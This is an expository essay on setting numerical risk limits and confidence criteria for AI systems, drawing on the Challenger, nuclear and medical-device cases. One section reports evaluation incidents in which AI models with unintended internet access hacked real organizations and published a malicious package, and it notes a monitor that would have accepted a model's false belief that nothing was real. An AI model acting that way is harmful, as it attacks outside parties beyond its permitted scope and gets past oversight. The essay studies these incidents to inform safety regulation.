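Existing data could have narrowed the range. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design, and that great care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". They preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities.

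NASA officials also treated near misses as evidence of safety. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints on earlier flights, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. An experiment had shown that a ring would fail only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so they claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Since nobody understood why the damage varied between flights, nobody could rule out damage three times worse on the next one.

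The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If management's figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million. This is strong evidence against management's unsupported figure, but it gives little reason to reject numerical estimates in general. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was close to the actual rate, and so was an estimate based on the record of earlier rockets. The officials who set statistics aside were wrong by a factor of about 1,000.

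### When the argument itself is flawed

The chance of a mistake puts a limit on how low a risk anyone can credibly claim. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is only the probability *if the report's argument is sound*. The full risk has two parts:

total risk = P(sound) × risk if sound + P(flawed) × risk if flawed

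Suppose the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that a flaw would leave a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe. Then

total risk = 0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw accounts for 99.9% of it, so making the original calculation more precise would barely change the total. The worst-case mean, xy + (1 − y), has the same form, with the risk after a mistake set to 1.

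The table applies the formula to three claims, with all risks per million.

| Risk if sound | Total if the chance of a flaw and the risk if flawed are each 1 in 1,000 | Total if each is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| 1 | 2 | 101 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 100 |

Flaws in an argument barely matter when the claimed risk is 1 in 1,000, so they rarely cause trouble in ordinary engineering, but they determine the answer when the claimed risk is one in a billion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts an extreme case in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had co-written a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A one-in-a-trillion chance that the analysis was mistaken, combined with a one-in-a-trillion risk of disaster if it was, would give a probability 10¹⁶ times larger than that.

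#### How common flaws are

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in an argument's background theory, model and calculation. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the explosion released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

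To estimate how often safety arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model's estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all of them received the same scrutiny as papers in top journals. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time. These rates are rough proxies for the reliability of a safety argument, since most small errors would not change its conclusion. But long arguments offer many chances for error. A safety analysis for an earlier particle collider used about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

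That analysis did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions like those in the machine, but nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had not survived. The collider ran for five years before two researchers corrected the argument. Their estimate, less than one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, so P(flawed) alone does not show how much to worry.

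The weakest part of the formula is the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, because people can choose almost any value for it. A critic who always picks 1 in 100 could block nearly every deployment. A reasonable choice is the risk an assessor would have estimated without seeing the argument. For a new chatbot, that estimate might come from the record of similar models without the new safeguard.

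A separate argument for the same conclusion helps far more than extra decimal places. If a second argument also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments are flawed is 1 in a million. The total risk in the example drops from 1,000 in a billion to about 2 in a billion. If the two arguments share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the total rises to about 100 in a billion.

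#### What this does to a confidence level

Suppose an assessor has 99% posterior confidence that a model meets its limit if the tests were well designed, but thinks there is a 5% chance they were not. This guarantees an overall confidence of only 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, which is too low for a rule that requires 95%.

The confidence level y must therefore include the chance of a flaw in the argument, but for very small risks that isn't enough. In the one-in-a-billion example, the possible flaw lowers confidence in the claim by at most 0.1 percentage points. A system that passed a 95% rule before anyone considered the flaw would still pass easily, even though its mean risk is a thousand times higher. This is another reason to limit the mean as well as a percentile when the harm is catastrophic.

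### An assumption that failed in 2026

Companies test how well AI models can hack by asking them to steal secret information from a fictional target. These tests are supposed to run on machines without internet access. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have had internet access anyway. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, which made up three incidents, the models broke into the systems of real organizations.

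Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, the connection was open and neither company knew. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

Suppose somebody had earlier estimated a one-in-a-billion chance per run of harming an outside organization, on the grounds that a sealed machine can't reach one. The six runs amount to a rate of about 1 in 23,500, which is more than 40,000 times higher. Somebody had to check the machine's connection to correct the estimate, because more runs or a better estimate of Claude's hacking skill would not have corrected it.

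Anthropic also relied on the same assumption when it ran the tests without the safeguards it puts on released models. It did this to measure what the models could do, and it acknowledges that this is safe only if the tests are contained. It believes those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. In terms of the formula, relying on isolation greatly increased the risk if isolation failed.

Anthropic's first account of the incidents also had flaws. Its July search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. After finding it, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. In July, Anthropic also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly,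 and that it should not have relied so heavily on what a model wrote about its own beliefs.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehavior as serious as the Mythos 5 incident. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the incident because it accepted the false premise, stated in the model's written reasoning, that nothing was real.

### Whether to use any number for extinction

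In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) identify three ways to justify a probability to a skeptic and argue that none of them works for human extinction from AI. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with accidents among similar drivers, but AI extinction has no similar past events. The second is to calculate the risk from a theory, as astronomers do for large asteroids using physics and thousands of observed small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. The third is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

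Critics point to the 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of the answers between 0.25% and 12%. The median for skilled forecasters was 0.38%. Participants discussed their forecasts for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

A good record on other questions doesn't show that a forecaster can be trusted on rare disasters. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would greatly overestimate the probability of very rare disasters. With a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

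They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason. They therefore want policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Adding a confidence level would not resolve these objections, because a forecaster who has no basis for saying 3% also has none for saying "below 10%, with 95% confidence".

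#### Decisions imply a number anyway

The usual reply is that a decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Suppose a pause in AI development would cause 1,000 deaths by delaying medicine, and would prevent a catastrophe that might otherwise kill 10 million people. An official who wants to minimize expected deaths and rejects the pause is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 10,000. Similarly, a government that adopts only policies that are beneficial when the risk is negligible rejects every policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is high. One reader commented on the essay that policies should also be helpful on balance if the risk turns out to be high. The reader added that if the forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk.

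This reply is right, but people sometimes read too much into it. The official's decision shows only whether the official thinks the risk is above or below 1 in 10,000. It does not show that anyone's estimate is well founded, so a forecast of 3% should still carry little weight. The reply does show that a decision-maker often needs only a reason to think the risk is above or below some threshold.

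The objection is also narrower than its title might suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that forecasts can help companies and other private decision-makers, and they favor forecasting measurable milestones. Their argument applies fully to an extinction limit such as Stuart Russell's 1 in 100 million per year, and somewhat less strongly to the last steps of a risk model for biological attacks. It does not apply to the share of test requests that get a harmful answer, which anyone can count.

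### How people read words

Another reply is that people who agree on a word may disagree about the probability it stands for. In a study of avalanche warnings, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. Among people who use the forecasts, interpretations ranged from below 10% to 100%. This may be partly because a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche is high by avalanche standards. The meaning of "low" could vary just as much for AI, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 is low for a software fault but very high for a catastrophe.

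The same person may not always use a word to mean the same thing. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, some researchers find that each person uses a word fairly consistently, while others find that the meaning shifts with the context.

Official definitions of probability terms differ, and readers often ignore them. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as 66% to 100%, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) as 66% to 90%, and NATO as 60% to 90%. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes experiments in which people's interpretations matched the IPCC's definitions poorly. Giving them the table of definitions helped only slightly. Readers also interpreted extreme terms as closer to the middle of the scale, so they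 overestimated low probabilities.

Readers understand probability words better when the numbers appear next to them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested several formats on 924 people. When the text included the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", readers' interpretations matched the official meaning about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one-third when they had no guide.

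Numbers can mislead readers too. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Experts were bewildered, but they could at least see that they disagreed with her, which they might not have noticed if she had called the risk "low".

### The climate panel's two scales

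The IPCC tries to rate the probability of an outcome separately from the quality of the evidence. Its likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0% to 1%) to "virtually certain" (99% to 100%). Its confidence scale has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. The IPCC can therefore report that an outcome is unlikely but that the evidence is weak, which it could not do with a single scale.

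The two scales resemble x and y, but the IPCC's confidence is a verbal judgment and not a probability, so "unlikely, with medium confidence" does not translate into P(p ≤ x) ≥ y. Readers can easily miss this and take "low confidence" to mean "improbable". The panel added to the confusion in its 2007 assessment, where "high confidence" could mean about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, which made it hard to tell apart from "likely". Guidance from 2010 dropped the numbers from the confidence scale.

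The likelihood terms also overlap. Because "likely" covers everything above 66%, a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", and a reader can't tell whether a writer chose the milder word deliberately. The lower end of the scale is a bigger problem for AI. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 200 and one in a billion, so an intolerable risk of catastrophe would get the same label as a trivial one. A safety regulator could borrow the separate grading of evidence, but would need to attach the grade to a number.

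### Ranges of probability

*Imprecise probability* lets an assessor give a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. Lewis and colleagues recommended something similar for reactors when data were poor. They wrote that analysts should state the limits of their knowledge and should not be pressed to quantify the unquantifiable beyond putting bounds on it. Conservative Bayesian inference is related, since it reports the worst result consistent with what the assessor is willing to assert.

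Nobody knows the inputs to the flawed-argument formula well, so it makes sense to state them as ranges. Suppose the chance of a flaw is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the risk if there is a flaw is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. The contribution from flaws is then between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000. If the risk with a sound argument is negligible, the system meets a limit of 1 in 1,000 and fails a limit of 1 in 100 million, wherever the true values lie within these ranges. The assessor can't tell from these ranges whether the system meets a limit of 1 in 1 million.

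Reporting the combined range is more honest than reporting its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3 in a million. But someone still has to decide what happens when the limit falls inside the range. A cautious regulator would judge by the upper end, and so treat a system with a risk between 0 and 1 in 100 no better than one whose risk is certainly close to 1 in 100. The ends of the range can also be as arbitrary as the single number they replace. An assessor who distrusts every bound ends up with a range from 0 to 1, which includes every possible probability.

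### Rules without a probability

Some safety rules set no numerical limit on risk. The British duty to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, for example, requires an operator to consider what more it could do. This often means only comparing designs, which is the use of risk analysis that the NRC still trusted in 1979. A developer can see that a second filter blocks half of the harmful answers that get past the first, even if it doesn't know how many attacks those answers would lead to.

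But the developer needs at least a rough idea of the risk to decide whether the filter is worth its price. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 is worth $50 million, and halving a risk of 1 in 1 billion is worth $50. The duty also never prohibits a system that remains dangerous after its developer has done everything practicable. The British system handles that case with a numerical upper limit on risk.

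Other rules forbid a particular weakness. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A similar rule for hacking tests could be that no single mistake may put a model without safeguards on the open internet. This rule would have exposed the problem at Anthropic without any estimate of its probability, because an inspector would only have had to ask what else would stop the model if the connection turned out to be open. The rule does not limit the chance that two protections fail together, so a developer who complies may still be running a large risk. But it does not depend on estimates of how reliable each protection is, so it guards against some of the mistakes that would make a calculated x and y worthless.

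## Writing, applying and revising the criterion

Someone who has chosen a harm, a limit and a confidence level must still write them into a rule that a developer cannot reinterpret after seeing the results. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, suggest that a public authority make the value judgment by setting the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers. Testers then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate and compare it with the authority's figure. This division of work is useful even without their particular method, which leaves out deliberate attacks and assumes that certain model scores follow a bell curve.

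A complete rule needs eight clauses, which state the harm, the exposure, the limit x, the confidence level y and how to interpret it, what evidence counts, how to treat doubt about the argument itself, who judges, and when the finding expires.

### A criterion for a frequent harm

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines, and its developer has run a pilot with real users. The rule might read as follows.

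| Clause | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An answer that gives more than twice the maximum dose in the national prescribing guide | Two pharmacists can check it against the same book |
| Exposure | One question about a dose, from the mix of users in the pilot | Other users may ask riskier questions |
| Limit | 1 in 1,000 | The regulator sets it, not the developer |
| Confidence | 95%, meaning that a system over the limit passes at most 5% of the time | Nobody can read it as a 95% chance that this system is safe |
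| Evidence | 8,700 questions drawn at random, at most one per user, with no more than two recorded failures; graders must also catch all of 20 planted errors | The pass mark exists before the test |
| Model doubt | The finding covers only languages and user groups in the sample | More questions in English reveal nothing about answers in Urdu |
| Judge | Testers whom the regulator assigns | The developer cannot shop for a lenient one |
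| Expiry | After 12 months, or when the model or its users change | The evidence describes one system in one setting |

The number of questions follows from the other choices. As in the earlier example of planted failures, the 5% chance of error is split equally between the estimates of the chatbot's failure rate and the graders' catch rate, and the graders are credited with catching 83% of real errors. With two recorded failures in n questions, the 97.5% upper bound on the failure rate is 7.22/n if the graders are perfect. With 8,700 questions and these graders, it is 7.22/(8,700 × 0.83), or almost exactly 1 in 1,000. A chatbot ten times safer than required would fail this test about 6% of the time. If each expert reading costs $5, the test costs about $44,000.

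Anyone can do this calculation before the test, and a regulator should refuse evidence that could not have supported the claim. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark. Such a result multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by only 0.77. An assessor who began at even odds would still give the higher rate a 44% chance.

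Kaur also shows why an attack's success rate is a poor measure of its value as a test. If a team of attackers can break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign cuts the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the team can instead break 85% of safe models, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. The evidence clause for a harm that involves attackers should therefore require both rates, though the rate for safe models is hard to measure when nobody is certain which models are safe.

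### A criterion for a rare catastrophe

Testing a model on a sample of questions can't establish how often it will contribute to mass deaths, so the rule has to cover judgments as well as tests. Its main limit is on the mean risk, because a 95% rule doesn't account for how bad the other 5% could be. The numbers are again only illustrations.

| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Harm | A biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people and in which the model gave decisive help |
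| Exposure | One year of general availability, counting all users and all copies |
| Limit | A mean risk of no more than 1 in 10,000 |
| Confidence | Separately, at least 95% posterior confidence that the risk is below 1 in 2,000 |
| Evidence | A risk model with a range for each step, attack campaigns against the safeguards, and estimates from experts with a scored record |
| Model doubt | Both figures include the chance that the risk model is wrong; the developer names every assumption that could reverse the finding |
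| Judge | Two teams that the regulator appoints and that work separately |
| Expiry | After six months, or at once if a named assumption fails |

The four-step misuse chain described earlier shows how this would work. If the uncertainties in its steps are independent, the mean risk is about 1 in 20,000. Suppose the teams estimate a 1% chance that the risk model is badly flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of an attack if it is. The mean risk then rises to about 1 in 17,000, and the teams can be at least 98% confident that the risk is below 1 in 2,000, so the AI model meets both conditions.

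If the uncertainties are half correlated, the mean is about 1 in 5,400 even before the allowance for flaws, and the guaranteed confidence falls to about 93%, so the model fails both conditions. The list of named assumptions therefore has to include independence, along with others such as "nobody has stolen the model's weights" and "the safeguards work as well against real attackers as against hired ones". A reader who sees only "1 in 17,000" would not know which assumptions to question.

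Developers may set the chance of a flaw in their risk assessment too close to zero. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where a thorough assessment went badly wrong. Instead of relying on the developer's estimate, a regulator could require a safety margin, as the EU's Code of Practice does, but it would have to set the size of the margin. Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave such margins out. They also note that it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. For catastrophic harms it surely should, because passing a test on cyberattacks does not make a model less likely to contribute to an epidemic.

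### Three findings instead of two

A rule with only "pass" and "fail" gives a dangerous system and a barely tested one the same result. It is better to allow three findings. The criterion is *met* if the 95% upper confidence bound is at or below the limit, and *not met* if the 95% lower bound is above it. Otherwise the *evidence is insufficient*. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the findings are:

| Failures in 3,000 tests | Failures in 30,000 tests | Finding |
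|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 20 | Met |
| 1 to 6 | 21 to 39 | Evidence insufficient |
| 7 or more | 40 or more | Not met |

More testing narrows the middle range from 0.3–2 failures per 1,000 tests to 0.7–1.3, but never eliminates it. A system very near the limit may stay in that range indefinitely.

Levy and Perl propose that a repeat of the test should either confirm a certificate or invalidate it. That seems too harsh on the developer, because a system twice as safe as required fails a zero-failure test 78% of the time. One bad repeat therefore usually shows only that the evidence is insufficient.

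The consequences of that finding depend on who has the burden of proof. US law on new chemicals placed it first on the regulator and then on companies. The environmental group EDF complained of a "Catch-22" under the older law: to demand tests of a chemical, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) usually had to show first that it might be dangerous, which was hard to do without tests. Congress changed the law in 2016. SCHF, a coalition of advocacy groups, says the change followed serious concerns about the program's effectiveness. Companies now need a finding from EPA before they can sell a new chemical. If the information is insufficient, EPA must issue an order that prohibits or limits the chemical as far as necessary to protect people, and it may require tests.

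An AI rule could work the same way. If evidence on the medicine chatbot is insufficient, the rule might allow it only where a pharmacist checks each dose, while the developer collects more data. Under the biological weapons criterion, the rule should prohibit general release if evidence is insufficient. If the government had the burden of proof, as in the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, both systems would go ahead. The choice of who has the burden of proof matters most for catastrophic harms, because "insufficient" will probably be the most common finding for them.

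A model already in use needs a different default, because people may depend on it and withdrawing it could harm them. The regulator could set a deadline for new evidence and restrict the riskiest uses until then.

### Repeated attempts

A system exactly at the limit passes a 95% test one time in 20. If its developer can keep trying with fresh questions, 14 independent attempts give about an even chance of at least one pass:

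1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%

The developer need not intend to cheat. After each failure it might make a small change and honestly believe that the change helped.

Choosing when to stop has a similar effect. With a limit of 1 failure in 1,000, the plans described earlier allow no failures in 3,000 tests, one failure in 4,750 tests or two failures in 6,300 tests. Used alone, each plan wrongly passes a system whose failure rate is at the limit 5% of the time, but a developer who stops at whichever plan succeeds first will pass it about 9% of the time.

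The simplest remedy is to register the test in advance. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers to fix the model version, settings and exact prompts, and to disclose any pilot tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, requires a developer to state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the developer must also state whether it registered that interpretation beforehand, either publicly or with a credible third party. Registering with a third party suits prompts too dangerous to publish. But registration works only if the register also shows the tests that a developer abandoned. Otherwise, a developer could register 14 tests, report only one, and gain as much as if it had registered none.

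Developers need to improve their systems and try again, so a rule that allowed only one attempt would be too strict. A *shared error budget* lets them retry but makes the test stricter each time. The first attempt is allowed a 2.5% chance of a wrong pass, the second 1.25%, and the share keeps halving. The shares never total more than 5%, so the chance that any version over the limit ever passes is at most 5%, however many the developer submits. With a limit of 1 in 1,000 and no failures allowed, the first three attempts need about 3,700, 4,400 and 5,100 tests, so each retry needs only about 700 more tests than the attempt before it. Practice tests that cannot lead to approval don't use any of the budget.

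Updates to an approved system raise the same problem. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines rules that approve an update if it is not meaningfully worse than the version in use. If each update is allowed to lose one percentage point of accuracy, ten approved updates could lose ten points. Drug researchers call this drift "bio-creep". In simulations, it happened regularly under simple approval rules. Rules that controlled errors across the whole series of updates limited the drift and still approved most of the helpful changes that the simple rules approved.

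Feng and colleagues assumed that the patient population stays the same over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantee no longer holds if the data change, as they surely would for a chatbot whose users keep finding new uses for it. An error budget therefore does not remove the need for an expiry date.

Independent testers help only if the developer cannot choose among them. Otherwise, it could hire 14 testers and publish only the most favorable result, which is equivalent to running 14 tests and publishing the best one. The regulator should assign the tester, receive every result directly and keep the questions secret so that nobody can train a model on them. The tester's contract should not let the developer veto publication. Anthropic held such a veto over METR's review and did not use it, but a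 less scrupulous company could use one to hide its failed attempts.

A developer can still exploit the definition of the harm. A chatbot tuned never to recommend more than twice the maximum dose might often recommend 1.9 times the maximum. Graders can guard against this by recording the dose each answer recommends, not just whether it exceeds twice the maximum.

### Staged release

Some limits are too strict to verify before release, but a small release can provide evidence for a larger one. The FDA's two-stage rule for diabetes drugs used this approach. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how quickly the stages can grow, using driverless vehicles as an example. It focuses on the probability that the system will get through the next stage without a mishap, rather than on whether the failure rate is below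 a given limit.

The assessor begins with a probability π that the system has no dangerous faults at all. It then operates T times without a mishap. If nothing else is known about the failure rate, the chance of getting through the next kT uses is at least the smallest value of

(π + (1 − π)u^(k + 1)) / (π + (1 − π)u)

where u, the chance that a faulty system would have survived the first T uses, can be anything from 0 to 1. In the worst case the fault is rare enough to stay hidden so far but common enough to appear soon. With π = 0.92 and k = 5, the worst value of u is about 0.69 and the result is 95%. The table gives the initial confidence that Bishop and colleagues calculate for other cases.

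| Size of next stage, relative to use so far | For 90% confidence of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |

An assessor who starts with 92% confidence can therefore go from 10,000 uses without a mishap to another 50,000, then another 300,000, then another 1.8 million, with at least a 95% chance of no mishap at each stage. For very large stages, the past record adds little, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the starting figure.

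A growing fleet uses up its allowance in less calendar time than a fleet of fixed size. With a fixed number of vehicles, one year without a mishap supports the next five years of operation. If new vehicles enter service at a constant rate, it supports only about the next year and a half.

#### Why this suits only some harms

If an assessor is right to start at 92% confidence, the chance of a mishap across all stages is at most 8%. If a mishap would cost $1 million and the developer would then withdraw the system, the expected loss is at most $80,000, and many services are worth that much.

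If the mishap is an attack that kills 1,000 people, the same plan accepts up to an 8% chance of it, which is 800 times the illustrative annual limit of 1 in 10,000. Learning from the first failure would not help the people it killed. An assessor would have to start 99.96% sure that the system has no faults to bring the chance of a mishap in the next stage below 1 in 10,000, even if that stage is only as large as the record so far. That assessor would have put the chance at no more than 1 in 2,500 before seeing the clean record, so the record improves the estimate only fourfold. A small release may also provide no evidence about a catastrophe that requires wide access or a rare kind of attacker.

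Bishop and colleagues also point out that a single mishap proves the system has a fault and removes all confidence. Their method requires that neither the system nor the way people use it change between stages, so a summer of safe driving doesn't support a claim about winter. They think the method could cover the whole life of a simple vehicle in a controlled place such as a mine, but only the early life of a car for public roads.

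Hardly anyone would give a language model a 92% chance of having no faults. Bishop and colleagues allow the assessor to believe instead that the failure rate is so low that it would add little risk over the next stage. A rate of 1 in a billion, for example, would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the risk over 1.8 million uses. The developer still needs evidence for that belief.

*Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk on driverless vehicles, argues that building confidence from exposure alone puts other road users at undue risk, even when the argument starts from a system that is "probably perfect". It raises the same objection to phased updates and suggests building confidence in the safety case instead. The objection is strongest where the people at risk never agreed to take part. The calculation still shows how much risk they bear, if someone outside the company checks the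 starting figure.

### Counting harm after release

Once a system is in general use, the developer can compare its record with the limit, but the number of complaints is an unreliable measure of that record. Suppose the medicine chatbot answers a million dose questions a month and users report 50 dangerous answers. There were about 500 dangerous answers, half the limit, if users report one in ten of them, but about 5,000, five times the limit, if they report one in 100.

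The reporting rate is hard to estimate. If an audit finds 20 dangerous answers and users had reported only one of them, the 95% interval for the reporting rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%. The 50 reports could then represent anywhere from 200 to 40,000 dangerous answers. Having graders review a random sample of conversations each month is better because it measures the rate of dangerous answers directly. User reports are still useful for discovering kinds of harm that nobody had thought to look for. Public collections of AI incidents are even less representative than user reports because, as Ziosi and colleagues note, many rely on voluntary reports and may favor the events that attract the most attention.

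Monthly checks are repeated tests, so the error budget has to cover them too. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a system exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

A year without an attack is almost no evidence that the biological weapons criterion is being met. Even if the true risk were 1 in 100 a year, 100 times the limit, 99% of years would pass without an attack. The assessors should instead monitor the named assumptions, for example by checking whether attackers have found a reliable way around the safeguards.

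### How much old evidence still counts

Developers change their models often. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that nobody could afford to repeat a full program of road tests before each software update. They propose starting from a reasonable, evidence-based expectation that the vehicle will be safe enough, then using data from the road to strengthen that expectation. They add that this approach depends on a robust safety culture, which a regulator cannot easily measure.

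Old evidence should count only partly toward a new version, because carrying it all over gives too much credit and discarding it all wastes useful information. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate this partial credit for a driverless car that has operated safely in winter and will now operate in summer. The claim being assessed is that the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 driving situations in summer. In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter and, for each season, 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 driving situations.

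After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident in the claim. Adding 1,000 from winter raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. The benefit of adding winter situations levels off, because they cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

This example changes only the car's surroundings, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the software for future work. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes related methods for vehicles that change over time, but some of these require a justified belief that the change was an improvement. Such a belief about a retrained language model is harder to defend than a belief about the weather. One eighth therefore looks optimistic for old evidence about a new model, and a regulator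 with no better argument should give that evidence less weight.

The expiry clause can still exempt some changes. In 2019 the FDA proposed that makers of medical software list the changes they plan and the procedure they will use to keep the product safe. Once the agency had approved both, the maker could release those changes without a new review. The developer of the medicine chatbot might list updates to the prescribing guide and stricter filters, but a new underlying model would need a new finding.

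### What a regulator or court could enforce

The medicine criterion is about as enforceable as an ordinary product test. A court can establish whether the developer registered the test, used the right sample, reported every attempt and stopped when the finding expired. The judge does not have to decide what an "acceptable" risk is. Levy and Perl expect the authority's figure to affect civil liability too, since a victim could point to a limit the developer had exceeded.

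The biological weapons criterion is harder to enforce, because nobody can check whether the estimate was right. An attack would be a strong reason to suspect the estimate, but not proof that it was wrong, since an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can happen to a careful company. A court could still punish a developer for hiding an assumption, interfering with the two teams or releasing the model without a finding, but it could not sensibly punish one because the true risk was 1 in 8,000. A binding limit would also reward optimistic estimates, because companies would have an incentive to prefer experts who believe the uncertainties are independent.

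There is a good case for using a numerical risk tolerance as guidance first, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did with its safety goals. California's SB 53 takes a related approach. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while government bodies check their claims, so that the evidence can inform later policy. The paper reports that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

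A limit issued as guidance may never become binding. A company can ignore guidance when a competitor is about to release a model, and a catastrophe could happen during the trial. Raman and colleagues argue for thresholds that are "good, not perfect" and that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. The trial period should therefore have a fixed end and a test of whether the limit is ready to become binding. If the two teams usually reach the same finding about the same model, it is ready. If they often disagree, the regulator should revise the method before relying on the number.

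The regulator can make the rest of the rule binding without waiting for that. Criteria for frequent harms could take effect at once. For catastrophic harms, the regulator could immediately require companies to register tests, state their assumptions, accept outside assessors and publish the assessors' finding. A company that released a model after a finding of "evidence insufficient" would then at least have to explain publicly why it went ahead.
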